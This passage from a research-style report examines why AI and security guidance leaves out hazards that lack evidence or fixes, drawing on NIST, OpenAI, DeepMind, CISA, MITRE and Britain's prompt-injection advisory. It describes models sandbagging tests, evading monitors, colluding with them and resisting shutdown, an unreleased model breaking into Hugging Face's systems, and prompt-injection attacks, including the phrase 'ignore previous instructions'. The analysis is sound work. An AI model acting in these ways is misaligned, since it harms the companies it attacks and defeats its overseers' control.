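The third view is that writers of guidance leave a hazard out when nobody has demonstrated it or can measure it. People can rarely fix a problem they don't understand, so hazards with poor evidence are often the ones without a fix, and an outsider could mistake one reason for the other. If this view is right, few writers leave a hazard out because it has no fix. Persuading editors to accept entries without a remedy would then change little, and getting deceptive alignment into more guidance would require better research on it.

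NIST and a few AI developers have published reasons for what they leave out. Most of those reasons concern evidence, though many developers give none.

### Telling the two filters apart

One test is whether the writers would list a hazard if someone found a fix for it but the evidence for the hazard stayed the same. If they would, the lack of a fix had been keeping it out. If they would still leave it out, weak evidence is the more likely reason, but they might require both evidence and a fix. To find out, one also has to ask whether they would list the hazard if good evidence appeared and there was still no fix.

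| If a fix appears but no new evidence | If good evidence appears but no fix | What keeps the hazard out |
|---|---|---|
| They list it | They leave it out | The actionability filter |
| They leave it out | They list it | The evidence filter |
| They leave it out | They leave it out | Both filters, or another reason such as the document's scope |
| They list it | They list it | The lack of both, since either would be enough |

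Readers can sometimes answer the second question from later events. Researchers have recently learned a good deal about how models behave when they recognise a test, but nobody has found a complete fix. An editor who adds this hazard at the next revision was probably waiting for evidence, as OWASP may have been before it listed rogue agents, but one who knows the research and still omits the hazard has some other reason. If a page's owners haven't revised it since, as may be true of the checklist the refund team used, readers can't draw either conclusion.

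The first question doesn't work well for deceptive alignment, because a fix is unlikely to appear without new evidence. To show that a training method had removed a model's hidden goals, researchers would need a way to tell a deceptive model from an honest one, and they would need the same thing to show that the hazard exists.

### NIST's rule on speculative risks

The clearest example of guidance that selects risks by evidence is the Generative AI Profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use systems that generate text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them. NIST limited it to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing and left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. It planned to add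 risks in later revisions as evidence for them became available.

A good study of one of the speculative risks might have met this condition, but a fix would not have. The rest of the list is also consistent with choosing risks by the strength of the evidence. It includes confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content as true. NIST calls this "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", so builders can't expect to remove it while the design stays the same. NIST still lists it because the evidence that it happens is overwhelming.

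NIST's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with the rule. It describes what AI may do "in the future" and cites studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. Strictly speaking, nobody had shown the hazard, but researchers had measured it and could measure it again as models improved. NIST seems to have required only that researchers had studied a hazard, even if they found little. A hazard that nobody knows how to study would fail even this looser version of the rule.

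NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. An unknown probability isn't necessarily low, so leaving out hazards because the evidence is poor can mean leaving out some of the largest risks. NIST could answer that an organisation can't divide its budget among risks that nobody can estimate, and it does describe the science of measuring AI as immature. That is a reason to give speculative risks less space, but it doesn't explain why the guidance shouldn't at least name them.

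Guidance that filters hazards by evidence also needs regular revision. According to an unsigned reference page, *NIST AI 600-1*, NIST had not changed the profile by early 2026. Its list therefore reflected what researchers knew in mid-2024, before most of the work on test awareness that the refund team would want to read.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs how the company itself handles the most dangerous capabilities of its models. OpenAI gives its closest attention to "Tracked Categories", for which it tests every major release and prepares safeguards in advance. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

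- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
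- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

None of the criteria requires a fix. Nor does the fifth favour hazards without one, because it is about harm that nobody can undo, which is different from a hazard that nobody can prevent. OpenAI's treatment of its top danger level, "Critical", is better evidence for the third view. In April 2025 OpenAI listed that level even though it had not specified adequate safeguards for it, and its instruction was to halt further development until it had. About 16 months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had waited for safeguards before listing the level, it might have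 had no threshold to judge Astra by.

There is some evidence on the other side. In its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI describes the tracked areas as ones where it has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". This may only describe how things stood at the time, but it leaves open the possibility that OpenAI found it easier to track hazards it already had some defence against.

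Capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't meet the criteria can go into "Research Categories". OpenAI put five there:

| Research Category | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in a test from how it performs in real conditions, so that the test is no longer valid |
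| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with the models that monitor it, or sabotage its safeguards |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create such a threat |

OpenAI's reasons for the omissions are mostly about evidence. It considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication (accounts of how they would lead to harm) too immature. It can't fully study nuclear weapons because much of the information is classified. Other capabilities, which seem to include sandbagging, may not cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against other hazards.

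Sandbagging also shows a weakness in any rule that hazards must be measurable, because such a rule treats a hidden hazard much like one that doesn't exist. The better a model hides its abilities in a test, the less the test reveals, so the most serious cases are the hardest to measure. The same is true of deceptive alignment, which overlaps with both sandbagging and undermining safeguards.

OpenAI's categories reduce this problem, because a Research Category still has consequences. When OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it can look for a better test or assume that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate. If a model has dangerous capabilities in a tracked area and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI must address this in its case for those safeguards. The company also committed to develop better measurements and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. A document can therefore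 include a hazard with weak evidence without giving it the same status as a measured one.

Persuasion is the clearest case in which the lack of a fix seems to have mattered. OpenAI tracked it until 2025, then removed it without making it a Research Category. OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The second reason resembles an actionability filter, since OpenAI was saying it could not solve the problem alone. But a fix would not have been enough to restore the entry, because persuasion would still not have met the definition of severe harm.

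### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. Loss of control includes much of what OpenAI had left in its Research Categories.

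The new entry on loss of control describes three tiers of capability. A model in the lowest tier may subtly underperform in a test if someone instructs it to. One in the middle tier can reliably evade several methods of detection. One in the top tier is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its evasion of human control. OpenAI lists this top tier even though builders could neither fix the hazard nor reliably detect it.

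The law is the most likely explanation for the change, since OpenAI wrote the document to show how it meets California's and the EU's requirements. Better evidence doesn't seem to explain it. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory due to its nascency" and also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Nor had anyone found a fix. A legal duty can apparently lead a developer to list a hazard without better evidence or a fix.

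OpenAI also describes a rule that calls for more caution when evidence is weak. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence. Apollo reasoned similarly about Astra's low rate of misbehaviour. An editor could likewise list a severe hazard until someone had good evidence against it, as long as the hazard met some minimum standard, such as OpenAI's requirement of a plausible causal path.

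The second document did not replace the first, which OpenAI still called "the foundation" of its approach. But in August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for a broader approach: early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, and an incident during testing in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September OpenAI was still judging Astra by the 2025 version of the framework.

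OpenAI has since begun to publish more of the missing evidence. Later in September, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had seen in its models over the previous six months. If reports like these lead OpenAI to move sandbagging or undermining safeguards into its Tracked Categories while both still lack a fix, that would strongly support the third view.

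### How well other developers explain their omissions

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They drew up 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

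One criterion is whether a company justifies leaving out risks that appear in the research literature. To score highly, the company must either cover all the main risks or support each omission with published research, its own openly described threat modelling, or the judgement of named outside experts. It earns further credit for specifying what would make it start monitoring an omitted risk.

| Score for justifying omissions | Companies |
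|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

The scores involve judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a company with good private reasons could still get 0%. But a 0% score does mean that readers of the framework can't tell which filter the company used, if either. The third view therefore rests on the few companies that explain themselves, which may not be typical. A company with both reasons might also publish only "the evidence is immature", because it is more respectable than "we don't know what to do about it".

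Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, gives the most explicit evidence-based reason for leaving out risks. It excludes autonomy and self-replication, along with nuclear and radiological risks, because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Its score is still low. Stelling and colleagues object that Cohere doesn't explain how it reached this decision or what would change it. Unless a company says what would change its decision, it could keep excluding a risk for lack of evidence however much evidence appeared.

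Google DeepMind, by contrast, includes misalignment and was the only company to define levels of it, based on "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to plan ways around human control. But it excludes misalignment from its risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it would tolerate a risk, because the levels are "exploratory and intended for illustration only". It was still researching what to do about models at the higher level. Misalignment therefore made the list despite weak evidence and the lack of a fix, but the weak evidence kept it out of the acceptance criteria, so it has less force than other entries.

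Anthropic's record suggests that other reasons matter too. Stelling and colleagues criticise its framework for not explaining why it gave cyberattacks a lower priority than other risks. Cyberattacks are hardly speculative, and defenders know many ways to reduce them, so neither weak evidence nor the lack of a fix explains this choice. The criticism applies to the May 2025 version of the framework. The scores don't cover the third version, published in February 2026, in which Anthropic moved away from promising to pause development on its own.

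Google DeepMind and OpenAI list loss of control as a hazard, whereas Amazon and Meta do not. None of these companies has a complete fix for it, and all of them can read the same published research, so neither the lack of a fix nor the state of the evidence can explain the difference. The companies must differ in how much evidence they want, in how useful they expect an entry to be, or in something else, such as how much they want to commit to publicly.

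### Why a simple count can mislead

Suppose a researcher looks up 40 hazards, 20 with a fix and 20 without, in a large set of documents, and finds that the documents list 65% of the fixable hazards but only 35% of the unfixable ones. Leaving out hazards solely because the evidence for them is weak could produce exactly the same figures, even though they seem to strongly suggest that hazards are left out because they have no fix.

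Suppose that 20 of the 40 hazards are well evidenced and 15 of those have a fix, while only 5 of the 20 weakly evidenced hazards have one. The writers list 80% of the well-evidenced hazards and 20% of the others, and pay no attention to whether a fix exists:

| | Has a fix | Has no fix |
|---|---|---|
| Well evidenced | 12 of 15 listed (80%) | 4 of 5 listed (80%) |
| Weakly evidenced | 1 of 5 listed (20%) | 3 of 15 listed (20%) |
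| All hazards | 13 of 20 listed (65%) | 7 of 20 listed (35%) |

Within each row, having a fix makes no difference. The 30-percentage-point gap in the bottom row appears only because most of the fixable hazards have strong evidence.

A fair comparison therefore has to use hazards with equally good evidence. If writers list well-evidenced hazards less often when those hazards have no fix, they are probably applying an actionability filter. Prompt injection and confabulation are both in the top right-hand cell of the table. OWASP lists the first and NIST the second, which suggests that such hazards do get into guidance, but two famous examples can't show how often. In a cell with only five hazards, adding or removing one entry changes the rate by 20 percentage points, so the researcher would need many more than 40 hazards to detect a modest effect.

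The researcher would also have to grade the evidence without knowing which hazards had fixes. Someone who knew that a hazard had a well-tested remedy might rate the hazard itself as better established.

### Why the evidence may be missing

Some people argue that governments should regulate AI only where they have good evidence of harm, an approach known as evidence-based AI policy. Critics object that the amount of evidence depends on what people choose to study, and that few will study a hazard they expect to be unable to do anything about. If so, the lack of a fix indirectly explains many of the omissions, because it discourages research and guidance then leaves out the hazard for lack of evidence.

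To illustrate the objection, suppose that nobody had studied any of the 40 hazards at first, and that researchers then produced good evidence for 15 of the fixable ones but only 5 of the unfixable ones, because they preferred problems they could solve. The result is the same table as before. If the researchers had divided their attention evenly and produced good evidence for 10 of each, the writers would have listed 10 of the 20 hazards in each group. The gap would have disappeared without any change in the writers' rule. In this example, comparing hazards with equally good evidence hides the effect of the missing fix, because a missing fix leads to omission by reducing the chance that researchers produce good evidence.

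But weak evidence may also be the reason a hazard has no fix, because engineers find it easier to fix a problem they can measure. In that case the third view would be right. The order of events could help show which explanation is better. The critics have the better one if research on a hazard usually grows quickly only after someone proposes a remedy, and the third view does if the research usually comes first.

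Deceptive alignment does not fit the critics' account especially well. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo all study it or its components, even though alignment training can't yet rule it out. Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect, which may be enough to explain the poor evidence. Nuclear risk is another exception, because secrecy limits the research whether or not anyone has a remedy.

The critics have a stronger case on hazards that nobody has thought of yet, including emergent misuse. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk before release. All 12 scored 10% or lower on this, and nine scored 10% or lower on monitoring for new risks after release. A company that doesn't look for new hazards will have little evidence of them, so if it filters hazards by evidence, it will leave them out of its framework. But the scores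 don't show why the companies aren't looking, and the lack of a fix is only one possible reason.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how evidence of a hazard can stay weak even when a remedy is available. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it thought most dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the model responsible was not being monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI could have monitored the model, but it had too little evidence of danger to think this necessary, and without monitoring it was less likely to get that evidence.

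Monitoring also adds to a company's computing bill. OpenAI now requires it whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations, and estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power those activities use. If a company is allowed to leave out hazards it hasn't measured, it can save that money and publish a shorter list of risks by not monitoring. This incentive is strongest for model developers, because outsiders often can't run the missing tests.

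Supporters of evidence-based policy reasonably answer that rules based on guesses can be burdensome and may address the wrong problem. Much of the dispute goes away if the evidence required depends on the proposed action. Banning a type of agent should require strong evidence, but testing for a hazard or mentioning it to builders should require less because it is much less burdensome. The refund team could justify keeping good logs of its agent's decisions on the weak evidence it has now, and it might learn from those logs whether it needs to do more.

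## How security catalogues and advisories treat flaws that cannot be fixed

Long before language models existed, security agencies were writing about flaws that nobody could remove, and some publish exact rules for what they list. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the clearest rule for listing only flaws that people can act on. It keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used.

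### Three conditions for a listing

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out what a flaw needs before the agency will list it:

1. It has a number in the CVE register, which identifies publicly known software flaws.
2. There is reliable evidence that someone has run malicious code against a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, even against a decoy machine, but a researcher's demonstration doesn't.
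3. There is "a clear remediation action", such as an update from the vendor.

The second condition requires evidence that attackers have used the flaw, and the third requires a remedy. CISA therefore leaves out a flaw that has no remedy, even if attackers use it every day, and a flaw with an easy patch if nobody has attacked it yet.

The CVE register itself has neither filter. A published record needs only a number, a description and at least one public reference.

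Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain the third condition on CISA's behalf in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, writing that knowing about a flaw "doesn't do defenders much good unless there's something to act on". CISA's staff search manufacturers' websites, security forums and mailing lists for a patch or official advice. If they find none, they press the manufacturer to produce one, which can take days.

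The list is short partly because attention is limited, and there were over 25,000 new flaws in 2022 alone. But limited attention does little to justify the third condition, which concerns remedies, because the evidence condition alone removes more than 96% of known flaws. *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 CISA order that created the catalogue, estimates that attackers have exploited fewer than 4% of them.

The better justification is that the 2021 directive required federal civilian agencies to deal with every listed flaw by a deadline, normally two weeks, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers. In *KEVology*, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, calls every entry a "million-dollar bug" because it sets off work at more than 100 agencies. Listing a flaw without a remedy would have required all of them to do something impossible, which is the problem the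 US court found with fining an employer for a hazard it could not prevent.

### Removing the product counts as a remedy

"Remediation" covers more than patches. An agency that can't update a product must take it off its network. In an entry added in December 2025 for a flaw in the database software MongoDB, CISA tells agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations or "discontinue use of the product if mitigations are unavailable". CISA also accepts isolation, in which the agency keeps the machine running but cuts it off from most of the network.

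A separate CISA order goes further, giving agencies a year to remove all edge devices that no longer get updates from their makers, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. Edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Once a maker stops updating a device, nobody will patch new flaws in it.

CISA therefore counts avoiding a hazard as dealing with it, much as the geneticists do when they report RYR1 variants so that patients can avoid certain anaesthetics.

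### The flaws that still don't qualify

Beardsley explains that although removal can count as a remedy, CISA won't list a flaw when the only remedy is to remove something that agencies can't do without. For example, if a core part of Windows had a flaw with no patch or simple workaround, an order to remove it would leave millions of federal workers without a usable computer.

He gives the example of a Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, after the malware that exploits it. It had a CVE number but was missing from the catalogue in early 2026. The National Security Agency had published a guide to mitigating it, but following the guide takes some effort and expertise. In practice, then, CISA must be able to demand the same action of every agency, which is a stricter test than whether a mitigation exists.

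Under this test, CISA can list a flaw that has no patch if the product is easy to give up, but not if the government depends on the product. The missing entries may therefore include some of the flaws that matter most. The same could happen with AI. A rule that includes a hazard whenever readers can switch the system off would work for a refund agent today, but it would exclude more hazards as companies came to rely on their agents.

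A second group of flaws is missing from the catalogue only temporarily. Attackers often exploit a new flaw before the software's maker has a patch, and CISA may have to wait for the patch before it can list the flaw. Goldstein and colleagues write that when no official patch can be found, CISA's staff arrange "alternative messaging" to tell the public about the flaw and what to do in the meantime. As with OSHA's letters to employers, the condition limits what CISA orders but not everything it publishes.

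VulnCheck, a private security company, keeps a rival catalogue without this condition and sometimes reports an exploited flaw before CISA does. Beardsley attributes the difference to the lists' purposes. VulnCheck wants to help customers detect attacks, and customers can ignore an entry.

CISA has also said that it removes a listed flaw only if the vendor's update causes an unexpected problem worse than the flaw itself, and that it restores the entry once the vendor has repaired the update. In the meantime, attackers can still exploit the flaw, and the evidence that they have done so is unchanged. CISA removes the entry because the flaw no longer has a usable fix, which makes this a clear case of an actionability filter.

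### Whether the filter helps

The catalogue does seem to get people to act. By the time it reached 1,000 entries, organisations were fixing listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster for flaws on internet-facing systems. Goldstein and colleagues also report that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. The directive did not bind the second group, so the catalogue probably has some influence even without legal force.

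These figures don't isolate the effect of requiring a remedy, though, because attackers were also known to use the listed flaws, which is reason enough to fix them first. To learn whether entries without a remedy would weaken the catalogue, CISA would have to add some and see whether agencies became slower to deal with the rest.

Even when a remedy has been published, readers may not be able to carry it out. Beardsley expects the flaws in three famous entries, including Heartbleed and Log4Shell, to persist for years. The faulty components are inside hundreds or thousands of products, and the usual scanning tools often miss them, so an organisation may not know it has software that needs patching.

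### The catalogue's rules in 2026

CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June. It revokes the 2021 directive, according to ExecutiveGov. An agency's deadline now depends on four factors: whether the flaw is listed, whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. The deadlines run from three days for the worst combinations to "fix on system upgrade", which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines as waiting for the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

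The three conditions for a listing still apply. In a bulletin sent eight days after the directive, CISA (2026) asked for a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and "clear mitigation guidance". "Mitigation" sounds slightly broader than "remediation", but one line in a bulletin is weak evidence that CISA meant to relax the rule. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026) reports that the agency listed four more flaws in November, with a deadline of the 12th.

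Like the old directive, the new one doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out this gap and notes that the three-day deadline assumes a patch or mitigation already exists.

Partial measures count for more under CISA's directive on security updates. An agency that takes a vulnerable system off the internet may get a later deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The flaw is still there, but fewer attackers can reach it.

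### A catalogue entry for attacks that are hard to prevent

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, took a different approach in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques. One version covers industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, water works and factories. MITRE links techniques to numbered pages on mitigations. Six of the industrial techniques link to M0816, MITRE's *Mitigation Limited or Not Effective* (2020), which says these attacks are hard to prevent because they abuse features the system is meant to have.

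One of the six is screen capture, in which an intruder records what an operator sees. To prevent it, a defender might have to disable operating-system functions that other critical applications need. MITRE tells readers this instead of recommending a measure that would break their systems.

Another example is the manipulation of an "I/O image". This is the copy an industrial controller keeps in its memory of the readings from sensors and the commands to equipment such as valves and motors. An intruder who alters the copy can make the controller misbehave. MITRE warns that there may be no effective mitigation and advises readers to "consider controls for assets and processes that lead to the use of this technique". In other words, they should concentrate on the steps an intruder has to take before reaching the controller's memory.

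The notes on the other four techniques vary in usefulness. The note on reading an I/O image, as opposed to changing it, gives the same advice about earlier steps. The note on listing a machine's network connections mentions only that intruders probably use common system tools, and the one on monitoring an industrial process repeats the general reason. These last two notes explain that prevention is difficult but give no advice on what to do instead.

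M0816 lets MITRE's writers fill in the "mitigations" field truthfully, without dropping the technique or inventing a token mitigation. But M0816 is itself filed as a mitigation, so a researcher counting the techniques with at least one mitigation would have to exclude it.

MITRE can do this because it doesn't issue orders. An engineer at a water company who reads that screen capture is hard to prevent hasn't broken a rule, and can decide to watch more carefully for intruders or keep sensitive information off the screen. MITRE last revised the page in May 2026, so the category has lasted more than five years.

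In industrial equipment, too, a flaw without a patch can still be mitigated. CISA describes mitigations as temporary measures that users can take to prevent an attack, and gives the example of a guide to protecting uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep equipment running in a power cut. Counting the industrial advisories published without a patch would therefore overstate how many flaws operators can do nothing about.

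### Meltdown and Spectre

Writers can also list a flaw without saying that it has no complete fix. This seems to have happened in January 2018, after researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most computers and phones. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. The researchers found that this leaves traces a malicious program can use to work out passwords and other secrets.

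CERT/CC, a US government-sponsored security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note on the flaws. VentureBeat quoted its central sentence: "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware." CERT/CC also told users to install the software updates companies were releasing, but warned that these would only "mitigate" the underlying flaw.

About a day later, CERT/CC deleted the sentence about replacing hardware and reworded its description of the updates to say that operating-system updates and some application updates "mitigate these attacks". The first version had made clear that some risk remained after the updates, but a reader of the new one could easily have missed this.

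CERT/CC explained publicly that it was "not currently recommending hardware replacement", that it wanted to give "accurate, actionable advice", and that its understanding of the flaws was developing quickly. In its first note it had mainly blamed processor design, but in the explanation it blamed a complex interaction between processors and operating systems.

A spokeswoman for Intel, which made many of the affected processors, alerted VentureBeat to the change and described it as a correction of "some inaccuracies". She said Intel was working with CERT/CC on a further correction to the phrase about application updates.

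The rest is conjecture. VentureBeat suggested that CERT/CC may have dropped the advice because every processor on sale had the flaw, leaving nothing to replace the old ones with. That would make it a plain case of the actionability filter, but CERT/CC didn't mention this reason in its statement. Intel's objections may instead have led to the deletion. Intel had a strong motive, since a public demand for new processors would have been enormously expensive, but a motive and a conversation about wording don't show that it asked for this particular change. Or CERT/CC may have decided that its first analysis was wrong.

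The word "actionable" in CERT/CC's explanation suggests that it deleted the sentence partly to make the advice more useful to readers. But the sentence described what would remove the flaw, and CERT/CC defended the deletion by explaining what it recommended. It could have withdrawn any suggestion that people buy new processors and still told them that the updates left part of the problem in place. That would have mattered to a company deciding whether to run its most sensitive work on a computer it shared with strangers.

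### Britain's advisory on prompt injection

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an advisory on prompt injection that includes the kind of statement CERT/CC deleted. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, tells builders that prompt injection will remain a residual risk and that no product will remove it.

David C thinks it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, because nothing inside a language model keeps instructions separate from data. Engineers have used that separation against SQL injection and other flaws. Some Arm processors, for example, enforce it by tagging sections of memory according to their purpose.

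He recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises builders to worry less about keeping hostile text out and more about what the model could do after reading it, and to assume that an attacker could gain direct access to every tool the model can use.

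David C borrows a simple but demanding design rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The refund team's customers can't approve their own refunds, so an agent that reads their complaints shouldn't be able to approve refunds either. The agent could summarise the complaint and file a request, and a person or an ordinary program that checks the order records would then decide.

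If the team lets the agent pay refunds of up to $50 by itself, it breaks the rule and accepts a risk to save staff time. The cap on each refund doesn't limit the total, because an attacker whose trick works could send 1,000 complaints and collect $50,000. The team also needs a daily limit on the agent's payouts.

The advisory is unusually direct about measures that don't work well. A filter that blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" won't help much, since an attacker can reword them. David C tells readers to "beware" any product whose sellers claim it can stop prompt injection, and to look instead for sellers who understand how their product reduces the risk. Such warnings are valuable because builders who are told only that a hazard exists might well buy the first product that promises to remove it.

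He fears that developers will repeat the history of SQL injection with AI, and that this time a fix may not arrive. SQL injection became common because developers built databases into websites before most of them knew about the flaw. Attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

Models have become much harder to attack since he wrote, as Astra's results in the Gray Swan tests show, but the risk still grows with repeated attempts. In those tests, a set of 15 attempts had a 27.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and an 8.5% chance against Astra. If every set of 15 had the same independent chance, 150 attempts would succeed at least once about 96% of the time against Sol and 59% of the time against Astra. The real figures are probably lower, because an attacker who has failed many times has likely picked a task where the model is hard to fool.

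This is the kind of progress David C thought possible, in which attacks succeed less often but the flaw remains. It also makes his advice on monitoring more useful, because an attacker who needs 150 attempts leaves many more traces than one who needs five. The team may be able to spot the failed attempts in its logs and block the account before an attack succeeds.

### Which security documents filter

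| Document | Must a flaw have a remedy? | Binding on readers? | What readers get when there is no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | Yes, but removing the product can count | Yes, for federal civilian agencies | An order to remove the product, or no entry if agencies depend on it |
| VulnCheck's catalogue | No | No | Notice that attackers are using the flaw |
| CVE register | No | No | A number, a description and a reference |
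| MITRE's ATT&CK for industrial systems | No | No | A note that prevention is difficult, sometimes with advice |
| CERT/CC's note on Meltdown and Spectre | No | No | Advice to install updates; the statement that they were not a full fix lasted about a day |
| Britain's advisory on prompt injection | No | No | A statement of the residual risk and ways to limit the damage |

CISA's catalogue is the only one of the six documents that formally excludes flaws that have no remedy, and the only one that requires readers to act. Six documents are too few to establish a general pattern, but CISA and VulnCheck make a fairly good comparison, because both list exploited flaws and differ mainly in whether readers must act. Internet standards also fit the pattern, since they must describe the attacks that a protocol doesn't resist.

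CERT/CC's note on Meltdown and Spectre suggests that voluntary advice can be filtered too. CERT/CC kept the flaws in the note but deleted the statement about what would fully remove them, so a researcher who checked only whether security bodies had listed the flaws would have missed the deletion.

CISA's filter also does less harm than the same filter would in a checklist for AI builders. A flaw that fails CISA's third condition still has a record in the CVE register, where security staff and their scanning software can find it. The nearest equivalent for AI is MIT's risk database, but a small team launching a refund agent is unlikely to search it for hazards missing from the team's checklist.

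## What AI laws, standards and builders' guides leave out

The European Union's AI Act has a limit similar to CISA's third condition. Article 9 requires companies to manage the risks of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its third paragraph limits this duty to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or "the provision of adequate technical information". A company might take this as permission to ignore any hazard that has no fix.

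Paragraph 3 of Article 9 excludes only risks that the company can't reasonably reduce by any of the methods the paragraph lists. Prompt injection has no fix, but Article 9 still covers it because ordinary software limits reduce the damage it can do.

In the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online text that includes amendments up to July 2026, this limit sits among several broad duties. The "provider", which develops the system and puts it on the market, must:

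- identify the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
- evaluate the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, and any others that come to light in data from real use
- eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and where appropriate add controls for those it can't eliminate
- inform "deployers", the organisations that use the system, and train them where appropriate
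- ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed in 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Because these duties do not bind anyone yet, courts have not had to decide what paragraph 3 excludes.

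### Two readings of paragraph 3

On what could be called the exclusion reading, Article 9 doesn't cover a risk that the provider can't reasonably reduce. Paragraph 3 is about "the risks referred to in this Article", so it applies to every duty in the list above. The provider would not have to identify such a risk, tell anyone about it or count it in the residual risk. The provider could then judge the whole system acceptable after leaving out the hazard most likely to make it unacceptable. In the same way, the refund team expected a gain of $55,000 because its checklist covered only fixable hazards.

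The drafting history gives this reading some support. The Commission's first draft in 2021 had no such limit. The Council, which represents the member governments, proposed one, but only for the paragraph on identifying and evaluating risks. The final text applies it to the whole Article.

Under the allocation reading, paragraph 3 merely divides up the work, so that providers deal with the risks their own engineering and documentation can affect and leave the rest to others. If most large employers bought the same hiring system, for example, an applicant it underrated might be rejected everywhere. No provider can design that risk away, but a competition authority or a labour ministry might be able to reduce it. This reading explains why the routes in paragraph 3 are all under the provider's control. It also fits paragraph 5, which requires controls for "risks that cannot be eliminated", so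 lawmakers expected Article 9 to cover some hazards without a fix.

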